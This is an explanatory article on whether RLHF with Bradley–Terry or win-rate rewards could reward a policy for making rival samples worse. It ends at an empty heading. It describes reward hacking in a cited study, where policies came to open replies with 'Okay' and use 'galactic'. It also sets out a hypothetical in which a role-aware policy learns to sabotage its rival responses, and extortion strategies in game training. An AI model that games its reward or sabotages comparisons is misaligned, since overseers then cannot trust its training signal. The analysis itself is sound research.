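# Coupling between sampled responses under Bradley–Terry preference rewards

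## What does it mean to reward a response by comparing it with another sample?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' answers. Developers usually collect these judgements as comparisons, in which a judge sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from qualitative feedback, such as a preference between two behaviours, instead of numerical rewards.

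Suppose a language model answers the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" twice. Response A explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, and response B blames the dry air. The judge, who may be a person or another model, picks A, and the training code adjusts the model's weights to make A more probable. If B had been gibberish, a much worse A would also have won, and the update would still have made it more probable. If training rewards a response for winning, making the other response worse seems to help as much as making this one better, which raises the question of whether the model gains from making its other answers bad.

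*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like most of the literature, describes a language model as a policy π that assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. A sample is one response drawn from the policy. The response it is compared with is its rival, y′, and the policy that supplies the rival is the opponent. The opponent may be the current policy, an older copy of it, or a mixture.

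### From picks to scores

Most methods turn picks into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the two scores as follows:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. If A has score 1 and B has score 0, A wins 73.1% of the time. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference matters, so scores of 11 and 10 also give 73.1%. Raising A's score from 1 to 2 therefore has the same effect as lowering B's from 0 to −1. Either change increases A's chance of winning to 88.1%.

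A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a single response and outputs the score r. Developers typically build it from a language model by adding a small layer that produces one number, and they fit it to judged pairs by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It needs pairs only during fitting and afterwards scores one response at a time. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scale, so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation before using them to train simulated robots and Atari players. They had learned those rewards from human choices between clips of one or two seconds.

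A preference model, by contrast, takes both responses together and outputs the probability that the first beats the second. These probabilities need not be consistent with any set of scores for the individual responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Three equal-sized groups of people judge three responses. Each group has a firm preference about a different pair and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Over the whole population, response 2 beats response 1, response 1 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 2, each with probability 2/3. No set of scores can reproduce this, since response 2 would need a higher score than itself.

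A preference model scores a response only in comparison with another, so giving response A a single score requires choosing an opponent policy and averaging over responses sampled from it. The resulting score is A's win rate, the expected probability that A beats a response from that opponent. The same response can therefore have different win rates against different opponents. Win rates can also be defined for whole policies, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that these can be estimated without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

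### How a reward moves the policy

Policy-gradient methods draw a response, compute its reward, and change the weights in the direction

$$\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Without b, the rule raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others.

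Here b is a baseline, and r − b is the advantage. Rewards from a few samples are noisy, and a baseline reduces the noise. It doesn't change the expected update as long as it doesn't depend on the response whose reward it corrects, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and multiplying it by a constant doesn't change that. In the bread example, if a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the baseline is ½, then A's advantage is +½ and B's is −½, so the update pushes the winner up and the loser down with coefficients of equal size.

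A comparison can enter through the baseline and have no effect in expectation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), one of the algorithms in Lambert's book, draws several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. Suppose there are two responses, and a reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. A's advantage is 1. If B had scored −3, A's advantage would have been 4, so A does benefit from B's low score in this pair. But B is equally likely to score low whatever response was drawn as A, so low scores for B raise the advantages of good and bad responses by the same amount, and the effect cancels in expectation. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, state that this requires each response's reward to depend only on that response. They prove that the cancellation fails once the reward depends on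 the rest of the group.

Preference training usually includes one more term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy's own starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats β as the control on how far the policy drifts. The best policy has a closed form, which Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) give in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often and nothing else, and their scores are 1 and 0. With β = 1 the optimal policy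 produces A 73.1% of the time. With β = 0.1 it produces A 99.995% of the time. (The first figure matches the earlier chance of winning because the same logistic function is at work, but it is now the frequency with which the policy writes A.)

Gibberish is normally very improbable under the reference model, so the penalty would greatly lower the objective for a policy that drifted towards it. The strength of this protection depends on β, and Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models now omit the penalty.

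### Where the comparison enters

There are four points in training at which developers compare responses.

The oldest is fitting a reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard recipe. A model already fine-tuned on example answers generates both responses in every pair, and the reward model learns from the judges' picks. Policy training starts after that, and the reward model then scores each new sample on its own.

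Developers can instead have a preference model estimate the probability that a sample beats one drawn from an opponent, and use that probability directly as the reward in the policy gradient. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, a page from Paul Christiano's AI control blog, describes a version in which both actions are independent samples from the current model and the gradient runs through only one of them. Christiano wanted to make judging easier. He found absolute ratings hard to give because his sense of how good an action was depended on what the system could do and on the alternatives. Munos and colleagues also use the preference probability as a reward, to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

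Group methods sample more than two responses per prompt. The best known, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), measures each response's reward against the group's mean. When the rewards come from a reward model, responses are compared only through this baseline. Some methods also compute the reward itself from comparisons within the group. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) does this for image generation, using each image's win rate against the others in its group as its reward. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) applies a pairwise preference reward to open-ended text.

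Finally, some methods optimise directly on pairs, without a separate reward model or a policy gradient. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each score with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model. Training then makes the judges' choices as likely as possible under that formula. Calandriello and colleagues call such methods contrastive because gradients flow through both the winner and the loser, whereas a win-rate method like that of Munos and colleagues takes gradients only through the sampled response. The pairs may come from a fixed dataset or be on-policy, meaning that both responses are newly sampled from the current policy.

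### Three meanings of "worse"

Saying that training "makes the rival worse" could mean that it lowers the rival's quality, its probability or its score. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from mixing these up.

A loss of quality means that the policy replaces the rival with worse text. For example, it might now claim that the light in the fridge toasts the bread, instead of giving the dry-air answer. A loss of probability means that the policy writes the same dry-air answer less often, say in 10 draws out of 100 instead of 30. A loss of score means that the answer's reward drops, for instance because somebody refitted the reward model, which can happen even if the wording and frequency stay the same.

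The worry is about the quality of responses. Preference training is mostly meant to make losing responses less likely, and a policy that blames dry air less often has improved. A loss function that lowers the loser's probability doesn't thereby reward bad writing. However, Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The rejected response's probability falls more, so the margin widens even as the winner becomes less likely. He reports a conjecture that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data, which may or may not be good.

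A response's score depends on the responses it is compared with, so it can change while the text stays the same. Munos and colleagues point out that a fitted reward model depends on which policy generated the training pairs, because each score is an implicit comparison with the other responses in that data. Where the reward is a win rate within a group, a response's reward drops when a stronger answer joins the group. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO favours responses that lower their groupmates' rewards, the result concerns only those rewards, since the groupmates' text doesn't change after the policy samples it.

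Training cannot change a response that has already been sampled. It changes how likely each possible response is, so rival responses get worse only if the model that generates them becomes more likely to produce bad ones.

### Two draws from one set of weights

The training code normally draws the two responses in a comparison independently, so the probability of a given pair is π(y|x)·π(y′|x). Suppose the policy answers the bread question soundly 70% of the time. Two draws are then both sound in 49% of cases, split in 42%, and both unsound in 9%. If the first is sound, the second still has a 70% chance of being sound, because the model does not have the first response in its context while it generates the second. A response can influence only later draws, through the weight update that the comparison produces. Whether training could favour that kind of influence depends on what the philosopher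 Joe Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the span of consequences to which the training updates are causally sensitive.

If the opponent is the current policy, the two responses are drawn independently, but the same weights generate both from the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt marks one as the sample and the other as the rival. Arbital treats this as an advantage because one learning system can play both sides. It also means that every update to the policy changes both sides. If an update cuts the rate of sound answers from 70% to 40%, the rivals become easier to beat, but the samples that have to beat them get worse by the same amount. Using a frozen older copy as the opponent removes this coupling, but then no update to the policy changes the rival.

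## Does a reward model trained on pairs link the two responses?

The oldest of these methods compares the two responses in a pair only while training the reward model, using the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as an ordinary two-class classification loss, with the preferred response as the positive class. If the reward model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher than the loser and rises to 2.13 if the winner scores 2 points lower.

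If the reward model gave probability p to the judge's choice, the loss pushes that response's score up in proportion to 1 − p and the other response's score down by the same amount. Training the reward model therefore links the two responses, because the change in each one's score depends on the other. But this step changes only the reward model's weights, not the policy's.

### Only differences count

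Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can differ from prompt to prompt. It could be +5 for the bread question and −40 for a tax question, and the reward model would fit the judges' picks equally well. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) works with Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. It fixes the constant by requiring the ratings to sum to zero.

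The constant does not affect policy training either. Subtracting a baseline averaged over responses to the same prompt removes it, and in the closed-form optimum it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. Because the constant can change when developers refit a reward model, a rise in a response's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses.

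### A frozen reward model scores one response at a time

After fitting the reward model, developers normally hold it fixed while they train the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) defines the reward at this stage as the response's own score minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it doesn't depend on a second response. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, replacing B with gibberish that scores −3 leaves A's score at 1 and lowers the average from 0.5 to −1, so the policy that wrote both receives less reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score, but the reward model's scores stay the same.

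### Retraining on the policy's own samples

Developers often refit the reward model during training because, as the policy changes, it starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was fitted on, and the scores become unreliable. In iterated RLHF, which Wolf and colleagues describe as widespread in industry, the current policy generates new pairs, judges compare them, developers fit a new reward model to the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new model's scores. The policy's responses in one round can therefore affect the scores in the next.

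Munos and colleagues work out how. They assume unlimited data and let the policy π supply both responses in each pair. The best-fitting scores then satisfy, for every response y that π produces,

$$P(y \succ \pi) = P_{\mathrm{BT}}(y \succ \pi)$$

The left side is y's true win rate against π, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. The two are equal for each response y, even if the fitted scores get individual match-ups wrong. Both win rates are averages that weight each rival response by how often π generates it.

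If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, one set of scores reproduces the preference probability for every pair, so it also reproduces every average of those probabilities, whatever the weights. This weighting therefore doesn't change the score differences, at least with unlimited data, and a policy that produces the same responses in different proportions gives the same ones.

Munos and colleagues prove that if the fitted scores give the wrong probability for even one pair, refitting on samples from some other policy with the same possible responses gives different score differences. The proof constructs such a policy from a response y and a rival y′ for which the scores give the wrong probability. It makes y′ more common and halves the frequency of every response except y′. The old scores then no longer predict y's win rate correctly, so refitting must change them.

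### A cycle of three responses

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, no set of scores fits the results, as with the earlier cycle. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for calculating the third win rate from the other two. Given the first two rates here, A should beat C 84% of the time, but it does so only 30% of the time.

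A policy that writes the three equally often gives each a 50% win rate, and the fitted scores are all equal. Now let the policy write C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each. Counting a response against its own copy as a half-win, B's win rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.64$$

C's is 0.50 and A's is 0.36. The fit ranks B highest and A lowest. The table shows this for several mixtures in which A and B share the remainder equally, with C's score set to zero.

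| Share of C in the policy's output | A's score | C's score | B's score | Predicted chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 80% | −0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 76% |
| nearly 100% | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 84% |

Response B and the judges' preferences are the same in every row, and the true chance that B beats A is always 30%. B's score goes up because the policy produces more of a rival that B beats.

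Differences of this size matter once a policy trains on them. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy for the scores in the 80% row writes B about three times as often as A at β = 1, and over 100,000 times as often at β = 0.1. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) make the more general point that when preferences form a cycle, a reward model has to break the tie somehow, and a tiny difference in its outputs can produce an entirely different optimal policy. They attribute the tie-breaking to noise in the training data. The example above has no noise, and how often the policy writes each response breaks the tie.

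People who rate game players have long known about this. Spearing and colleagues imagine three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. A balanced tournament gives them equal ratings, but if rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs, rock gets the highest rating. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that adding many copies of an agent inflates the Elo rating of any agent that beats it. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which ten copies of agent B lead the ratings to predict that A beats C with probability 0.631, when the true probability is 0.9.

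### Would gibberish do the same job?

In this example, C loses to B but beats A, so it is not a bad response. The original worry was about rivals that lose to everything, but using such rivals turns out to be a poor way to raise a particular score.

Suppose A and B are good responses, A beats B 70% of the time, and each beats a gibberish response D 99% of the time. When D is rare in the data, A's fitted score is about 0.85 above B's. As comparisons with D make up more of the data, the gap shrinks towards zero, because the fit increasingly reflects how A and B do against D, and they do equally well. If A instead beat D 99.6% of the time, the three win rates would fit the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly, and the amount of gibberish would hardly affect the gap.

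So a common rival raises the score of a response that beats it by more than the scores predict. A rival doesn't have this effect just because it is generally terrible. If a policy wrote more gibberish, there would be no particular reason for its better answers to move up relative to each other, and the gibberish itself would score very badly.

### How often do preferences fail to fit?

Mixed groups of judges are one likely source of misfit. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-copies of existing responses to the comparison data can substantially change the standard fit (with a small penalty on large scores), even though the copies contain almost no new information about the judges.

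The researchers also ran a small test in which GPT-4o mini wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they trained a reward model on the original data, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward. After they added near-copies, descriptions about art did. A modified fit that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours kept the rewards roughly stable.

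This is fairly direct evidence that the mixture of responses can change how a learned reward ranks them. It is weak evidence of how often that happens in real training, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. They built the dataset to contain copies, and they note that ordinary answers about Paris may not split so sharply by topic.

A preference model largely avoids the problem. It learns the probability for each pair separately, so with enough data and capacity, its prediction for A against B doesn't depend on how often the policy generates C. Munos and colleagues argue that developers can therefore keep a preference model from one round to the next and add new data to it, while they have to refit a reward model completely. With limited data, a preference model is still less accurate for pairs that are rare in its training data.

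### Does anything reward the sample that caused the change?

C's frequency raised B's score, but training would encourage this only if some update reinforced C for raising B's score. Wolf and colleagues' algorithm has no such update. In round k, the current reward model, R_k, scores each sample. The finished policy then generates new pairs for the judges to compare, and the developers fit R_{k+1} to those comparisons. If C was common in those pairs, B's score rises and round k+1 reinforces new samples of B, but the rewards of the earlier C samples do not increase.

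B now outscores C, so the next round of training makes C less common, which removes the reason for B's high score. In one version of the algorithm, each round also restarts from the original fine-tuned policy, so only the data and the reward models carry over.

Selection between whole policies could supply the missing credit. Balduzzi and colleagues raise this possibility for population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and keeps settings based on how well the agents perform. If settings are kept based on an agent's Elo rating, and weak copies of other agents inflate that rating, then the process rewards the presence of weak copies. Ordinary policy-gradient training on one language model has no equivalent selection step.

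The scores also depend on how the developers combine data between rounds. If they pool the 80% round with an equally large earlier round in which A, B and C were equally common, B's score is only 0.13 above C's, instead of 0.58. Wolf and colleagues, who ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, found that keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than the alternatives they tried. Overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising without real improvement, declined over the rounds but didn't disappear. However, they simulated the judges with a larger reward model, which gives each response a single score, so the simulated preferences couldn't form a cycle. The best explanation for their gains is that the new reward models were trained on the kind of text that the policy now writes.

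### Scalar preference rewards in current practice

Reward models trained on pairs have a narrower role than they did a few years ago. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) report that answer checks and unit tests have become the standard rewards for mathematics and code, and that many developers use written rubrics for open-ended tasks. They argue that preference reward models remain useful where quality is hard to write down, and they test this on clinical counselling and creative writing.

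In both tasks, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, and a GRPO-style update uses those scores. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. They compared training on the reward model alone with a method they call Dynalize. In Dynalize, a second language model reads a sample of recent responses and their scores every five steps, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and can add a penalty for such a habit. A third model checks every new response against the active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

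They measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories (scored out of 100).

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model as the only reward, its scores kept rising while benchmark results fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic". The responses got worse because the policy repeated what scored well. Each high score came from the response's own text, so no response was serving as a weak rival for another to beat.

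Dynalize also lets earlier samples affect later rewards, since a habit in one batch can lead to a penalty in a later one. As with retraining, the effect comes too late to change the rewards of the samples that prompted it.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs of the policy's own counselling responses to the roughly 30,000 existing examples. In each pair, a high-scoring response with no penalties was preferred to one with at least one penalty. The new reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Training the policy on it produced the same rise and fall in MindEval scores, though the policy picked up mostly new habits. Because the penalties and the old reward model determined the winners, this doesn't show what new human judgements would have achieved.

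## When a response is paid by its win rate, does the update reward weakening the rival?

A frozen reward model scores each response separately, so gibberish elsewhere in the batch doesn't change a good answer's score. A win-rate reward is a response's chance of beating a particular rival, so it is higher when that rival is weak. The bread answer about starch, for example, gets a higher reward against gibberish than against the dry-air answer. But training follows the derivative of the reward, and the derivative depends on which responses' probabilities the training code treats as adjustable.

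### Differentiating through one side

Paul Christiano gave a rule for this in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a blog post probably from around 2015 or 2016 (the copy on Arbital is undated). He writes a comparison as C(a, a′), a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when a is better, and assumes that swapping a and a′ flips the sign. For gradient ascent, he samples both actions from the current model and differentiates the expected comparison "with respect to only the first argument". The rule also applies to win rates, because setting C = 2P − 1 turns any probability of winning P into such a comparison.

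He states the rule without a derivation, but the derivation is short. Let θ be the weights of the policy that writes the sample and φ the weights of the opponent that writes the rival. The policy's win rate is

$$J(\theta, \varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\; y'\sim\pi_\varphi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Every comparison has one winner (a tie counts as half a win for each side), so P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. The two policies' win rates against each other then also sum to one, which means J(θ, φ) + J(φ, θ) = 1. If the opponent is the policy itself, both terms are the same number, so

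$$J(\theta, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

A policy that writes only excellent answers wins half of its comparisons with itself, and so does a policy that writes only gibberish.

Since J(θ, θ) never changes, its derivative is zero. That derivative has two parts, one for each place where θ appears:

$$\partial_1 J(\theta,\theta) + \partial_2 J(\theta,\theta) = 0$$

Here ∂₁J is the change to the weights that makes the samples better at beating the current opponent, and ∂₂J is the change that makes the opponent easier to beat. When both sides share one set of weights, these changes are equal and opposite. Code that follows ∂₁J improves the policy, code that follows ∂₂J would train it to lose, and code that follows their sum would leave it unchanged.

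An update could reward weakening the rival through the term ∂₂J, which Christiano's rule leaves out. Including that term would cancel the learning signal completely, but it wouldn't make the policy worse.

The cancellation uses only the fact that the two probabilities in each comparison sum to one, so it does not require the Bradley–Terry model and also holds for preferences that form a cycle.

### An example with two responses

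Suppose there are only two possible responses, a good one with score 1 and a bad one with score 0. Under Bradley–Terry, the good one beats the bad one 73.1% of the time, which is 0.231 above one half. The policy writes the good response with probability p, and the opponent writes it with probability q. Pairs of equal responses contribute one half each, and the other pairs give

$$J = 0.5 + 0.231\,\big[p(1-q) - (1-p)q\big] = 0.5 + 0.231\,(p - q)$$

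If the policy's probability p and the opponent's probability q are both 0.7, the win rate is 0.5. If q falls to 0.4 while p stays at 0.7, the win rate rises to 0.569, so a weaker opponent raises the policy's reward. But when the policy and opponent share weights, p and q are always equal, so the win rate stays at 0.5.

The derivative with respect to p is 0.231, whatever q is. If some outside cause made the opponent worse, the policy would receive more reward, but its expected gradient would not change. The extra reward is the same for good and bad samples, so a baseline removes it.

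### Who gets credit for a win?

In practice, the training code doesn't compute J exactly. It draws a pair of responses, y₁ and y₂, gets a judgement, and adjusts the log-probability of one or both. Let w be the probability that y₁ wins, minus one half. There are at least three ways to hand out the credit:

- First-only credit updates along w∇log π(y₁). The rival gets no update.
- Own-result credit updates along w∇log π(y₁) − w∇log π(y₂). Each response gets credit for its own win or loss.
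- Shared credit updates along w∇log π(y₁) + w∇log π(y₂). Both responses get credit when y₁ wins and blame when it loses.

First-only credit, which is Christiano's rule, has expected value ∂₁J. Own-result credit has expected value ∂₁J − ∂₂J = 2∂₁J, and shared credit has expected value ∂₁J + ∂₂J = 0.

The table shows this calculation for the two-response example. The policy's only adjustable weight is the log-odds of writing the good response, which it currently writes 70% of the time. A positive number means the pair pushes the policy towards the good response.

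| Pair (first, second) | Frequency | First-only | Own-result | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, bad | 21% | +0.069 | +0.231 | −0.092 |
| Bad, good | 21% | +0.162 | +0.231 | +0.092 |
| Bad, bad | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected update | | +0.049 | +0.097 | 0 |

The −0.092 update is the kind the original worry describes, since the code reinforced a bad response that lost because the response beside it won. But the policy draws the same two responses in the opposite order just as often. When the bad response comes first and loses, the code lowers the probability of both, for a net push of +0.092 towards good responses. Over many pairs the two effects cancel, leaving only noise.

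Own-result credit gives the same average direction as first-only credit. Halving it makes the expected size match too, and the resulting update is usually less noisy because it uses every judgement for both responses.

### Own-result credit in use

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) credits each response with its own result, but measures that result by the difference in scores instead of the chance of winning. The paper starts from a flaw in applying PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, to a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores can change the policy PPO produces.

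They begin with the ordinary policy gradient and use the policy's average score as the baseline. That average is also the expected score of a second, independent sample, so they can write the gradient in terms of pairs. Averaging over the two possible orders gives, for newly drawn samples,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_1) - \nabla \log \pi(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

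The prompt's constant cancels in the score difference. With newly drawn samples, using this difference as the reward gives the same update as RLOO with two responses, so here too the update does not, on average, reward lowering the rival's score.

Training takes several update steps on the same samples, so the policy moves away from the version that generated them. Wu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. In one version of their loss, a stop-gradient holds the rival's ratio constant while the update adjusts the other response's probability. They report that the method achieves a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model than PPO.

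In *GameSmith* (2026), a language model plays synthesised two-player games against a copy of itself. The training code credits each decision with the final return of the seat that made it, minus a baseline made up of that seat's expected return in the game and a term for the value of the current position. The update therefore penalises the losing player's blunders, even though the same weights were playing in the winning seat.

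### Why shared credit cancels

Shared credit has a proper use in games where both players can do well. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and on the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. In one part of their method, an agent plays against itself, and the update multiplies the log-probabilities of both players' actions by player one's return.

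When one policy plays both sides of a symmetric game, following the gradient of player one's expected return amounts to rewarding both players with the sum of their returns. The proof relies on swapping the players. Any sequence of moves is exactly as likely as its mirror image, so the two players have the same expected return. Player one's expected return is therefore half of the expected total, and their gradients are proportional.

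In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' total payoff can change. They get −1 each in a round if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, so shared credit trains the policy to cooperate with itself. Aghajohari and colleagues found that agents trained with this term cooperated in the first round and then copied the opponent's last move, while agents trained without it defected in the first round.

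They prove as a corollary that the gradient vanishes in a zero-sum game, where the two players' returns always sum to zero. The same result applies to win-rate rewards, which sum to one in every comparison, because shared credit rewards the policy for raising the players' combined return, and that total is constant.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that proposes strategies for both players of a zero-sum game in one output. Suppose the code scores this output once as the row player, with reward r, and once as the column player, with reward −r, and puts both rewards into the same GRPO group. The group's mean is then zero, and the same text gets equal and opposite advantages, so the update from the rewards is zero. This cancellation requires narrower conditions than Aghajohari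 and colleagues' result, but it holds for every batch, whereas their gradient is zero only on average. A penalty for leaving the reference model would still change the weights.

Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each output on how close its strategies came to a Nash equilibrium. They note that the exact cancellation doesn't apply when separate copies of the policy play the two sides. Own-result credit on independent samples also avoids exact cancellation, since the winner and the loser are usually different texts. If the policy draws the same text twice, the two updates cancel exactly, as they should.

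### What if the policy knows which response is the rival?

All these cancellations assume that the policy behaves the same way whether its response is the sample or the rival. If the prompt specified the role, the model could write the good response with probability p₁ as the sample and p₂ as the rival, and the sample's win rate would be 0.5 + 0.231(p₁ − p₂).

Shared credit would now push p₁ up and p₂ down. The policy would end up always writing good samples and bad rivals, with a win rate of 73.1%. This is full sabotage, and one set of weights can learn it. Own-result credit would push both probabilities up, because the rival would also get credit for winning. First-only credit would push p₁ up and never reinforce a rival for losing, although p₂ might rise too if the model generalised from one role to the other.

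An update can reward the model for writing a weak rival response only if a signal distinguishes the rival's role from the sample's and the rival gets credit for the sample's win. Ordinary win-rate training meets neither condition. Both responses come from the same prompt, so nothing marks which one is the rival, and the code either gives the rival no credit or credits it with its own result.

### Updates that do reward changing the opponent

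Researchers who work on games have also built updates that deliberately reward an agent for influencing its opponent. In Aghajohari and colleagues' main method, the opponent is a separate network called the detective. They give it information about how the agent would act in the current game and train it to maximize its return against that agent. The agent's update includes an extra term, the derivative of the detective's choices with respect to the agent's weights. This term moves the agent towards policies that lead the detective to act in ways that benefit the agent.

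The influence can be exploitative. When Aghajohari and colleagues left out the self-play term and used exact returns in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned a known extortion strategy, defecting as often as it could while keeping cooperation the opponent's best reply. These games are very small, and the result provides little direct evidence about language models. It does show that an agent trained by gradient updates can learn to exploit an opponent when the update includes a path through the opponent's behaviour.

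Win-rate training on independent samples has no path that rewards weakening the rival. Each update changes the opponent for the next round, but the code doesn't differentiate through that change. LOLA, an earlier method for games that Aghajohari and colleagues build on, includes something similar, because it optimises an agent's return after an imagined learning step by the opponent.

### A weak rival flattens the signal

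Under Bradley–Terry, a response's chance of beating any given rival rises with its own score. Averaging over many rivals doesn't change this, so a better response has a higher win rate against every possible opponent. No opponent, however bad, can make the update prefer a worse response on average. (With cyclic preferences this fails, since the response with the highest win rate depends on the opponent.)

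The rival does affect the size of the difference. The table shows the same good and bad responses, with scores 1 and 0, against each of four rivals.

| Rival's score | Good response wins | Bad response wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.245 |
| −2 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 0.072 |
| −5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.004 |

Against the rival at −5, both responses win almost every time, so their rewards are very high. But the difference between those rewards is 58 times smaller than against the rival at 0.5. A much stronger rival also shrinks the difference, because both responses then lose almost every time.

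Small differences are hard to detect when the judge reports only which response won. The expected gap is twice its standard error with about 30 comparisons per response against the rival at 0.5, but it takes about 2,000 against the rival at −5.

The effect is clearer with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the good and bad responses equally often, the opponent is frozen, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. If the opponent's response always scores 0.5, the optimal policy writes the good response 92% of the time. If the opponent's response always scores −5, the optimal policy writes the good response only 51% of the time. The policy earns a much higher reward against the weaker opponent but barely learns to prefer the good response.

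Score differences don't saturate in this way. Under Wu and colleagues' update, a rival at −5 gives the good response a margin of 6 and the bad one a margin of 5, so the gap between them is still 1. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the reward model's scores for very bad text.

When the rivals are sampled from the policy itself, any gibberish it writes is also rewarded by its win rate. Suppose a policy writes the good response 5% of the time, the bad one 5% of the time, and gibberish with a score of −5 the other 90%. Against the policy's own samples, the good response wins 95.9% of the time, the bad one 93.2%, and the gibberish 45.0%. The update therefore favours the good response only slightly over the bad one, but strongly favours both over the gibberish. As training makes the gibberish rarer, the gap between the good and bad responses widens again. Training would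 therefore push a policy that filled its output with weak rivals to produce fewer of them, at least while it still produced enough better responses to reinforce.

### A judge that favours the first position

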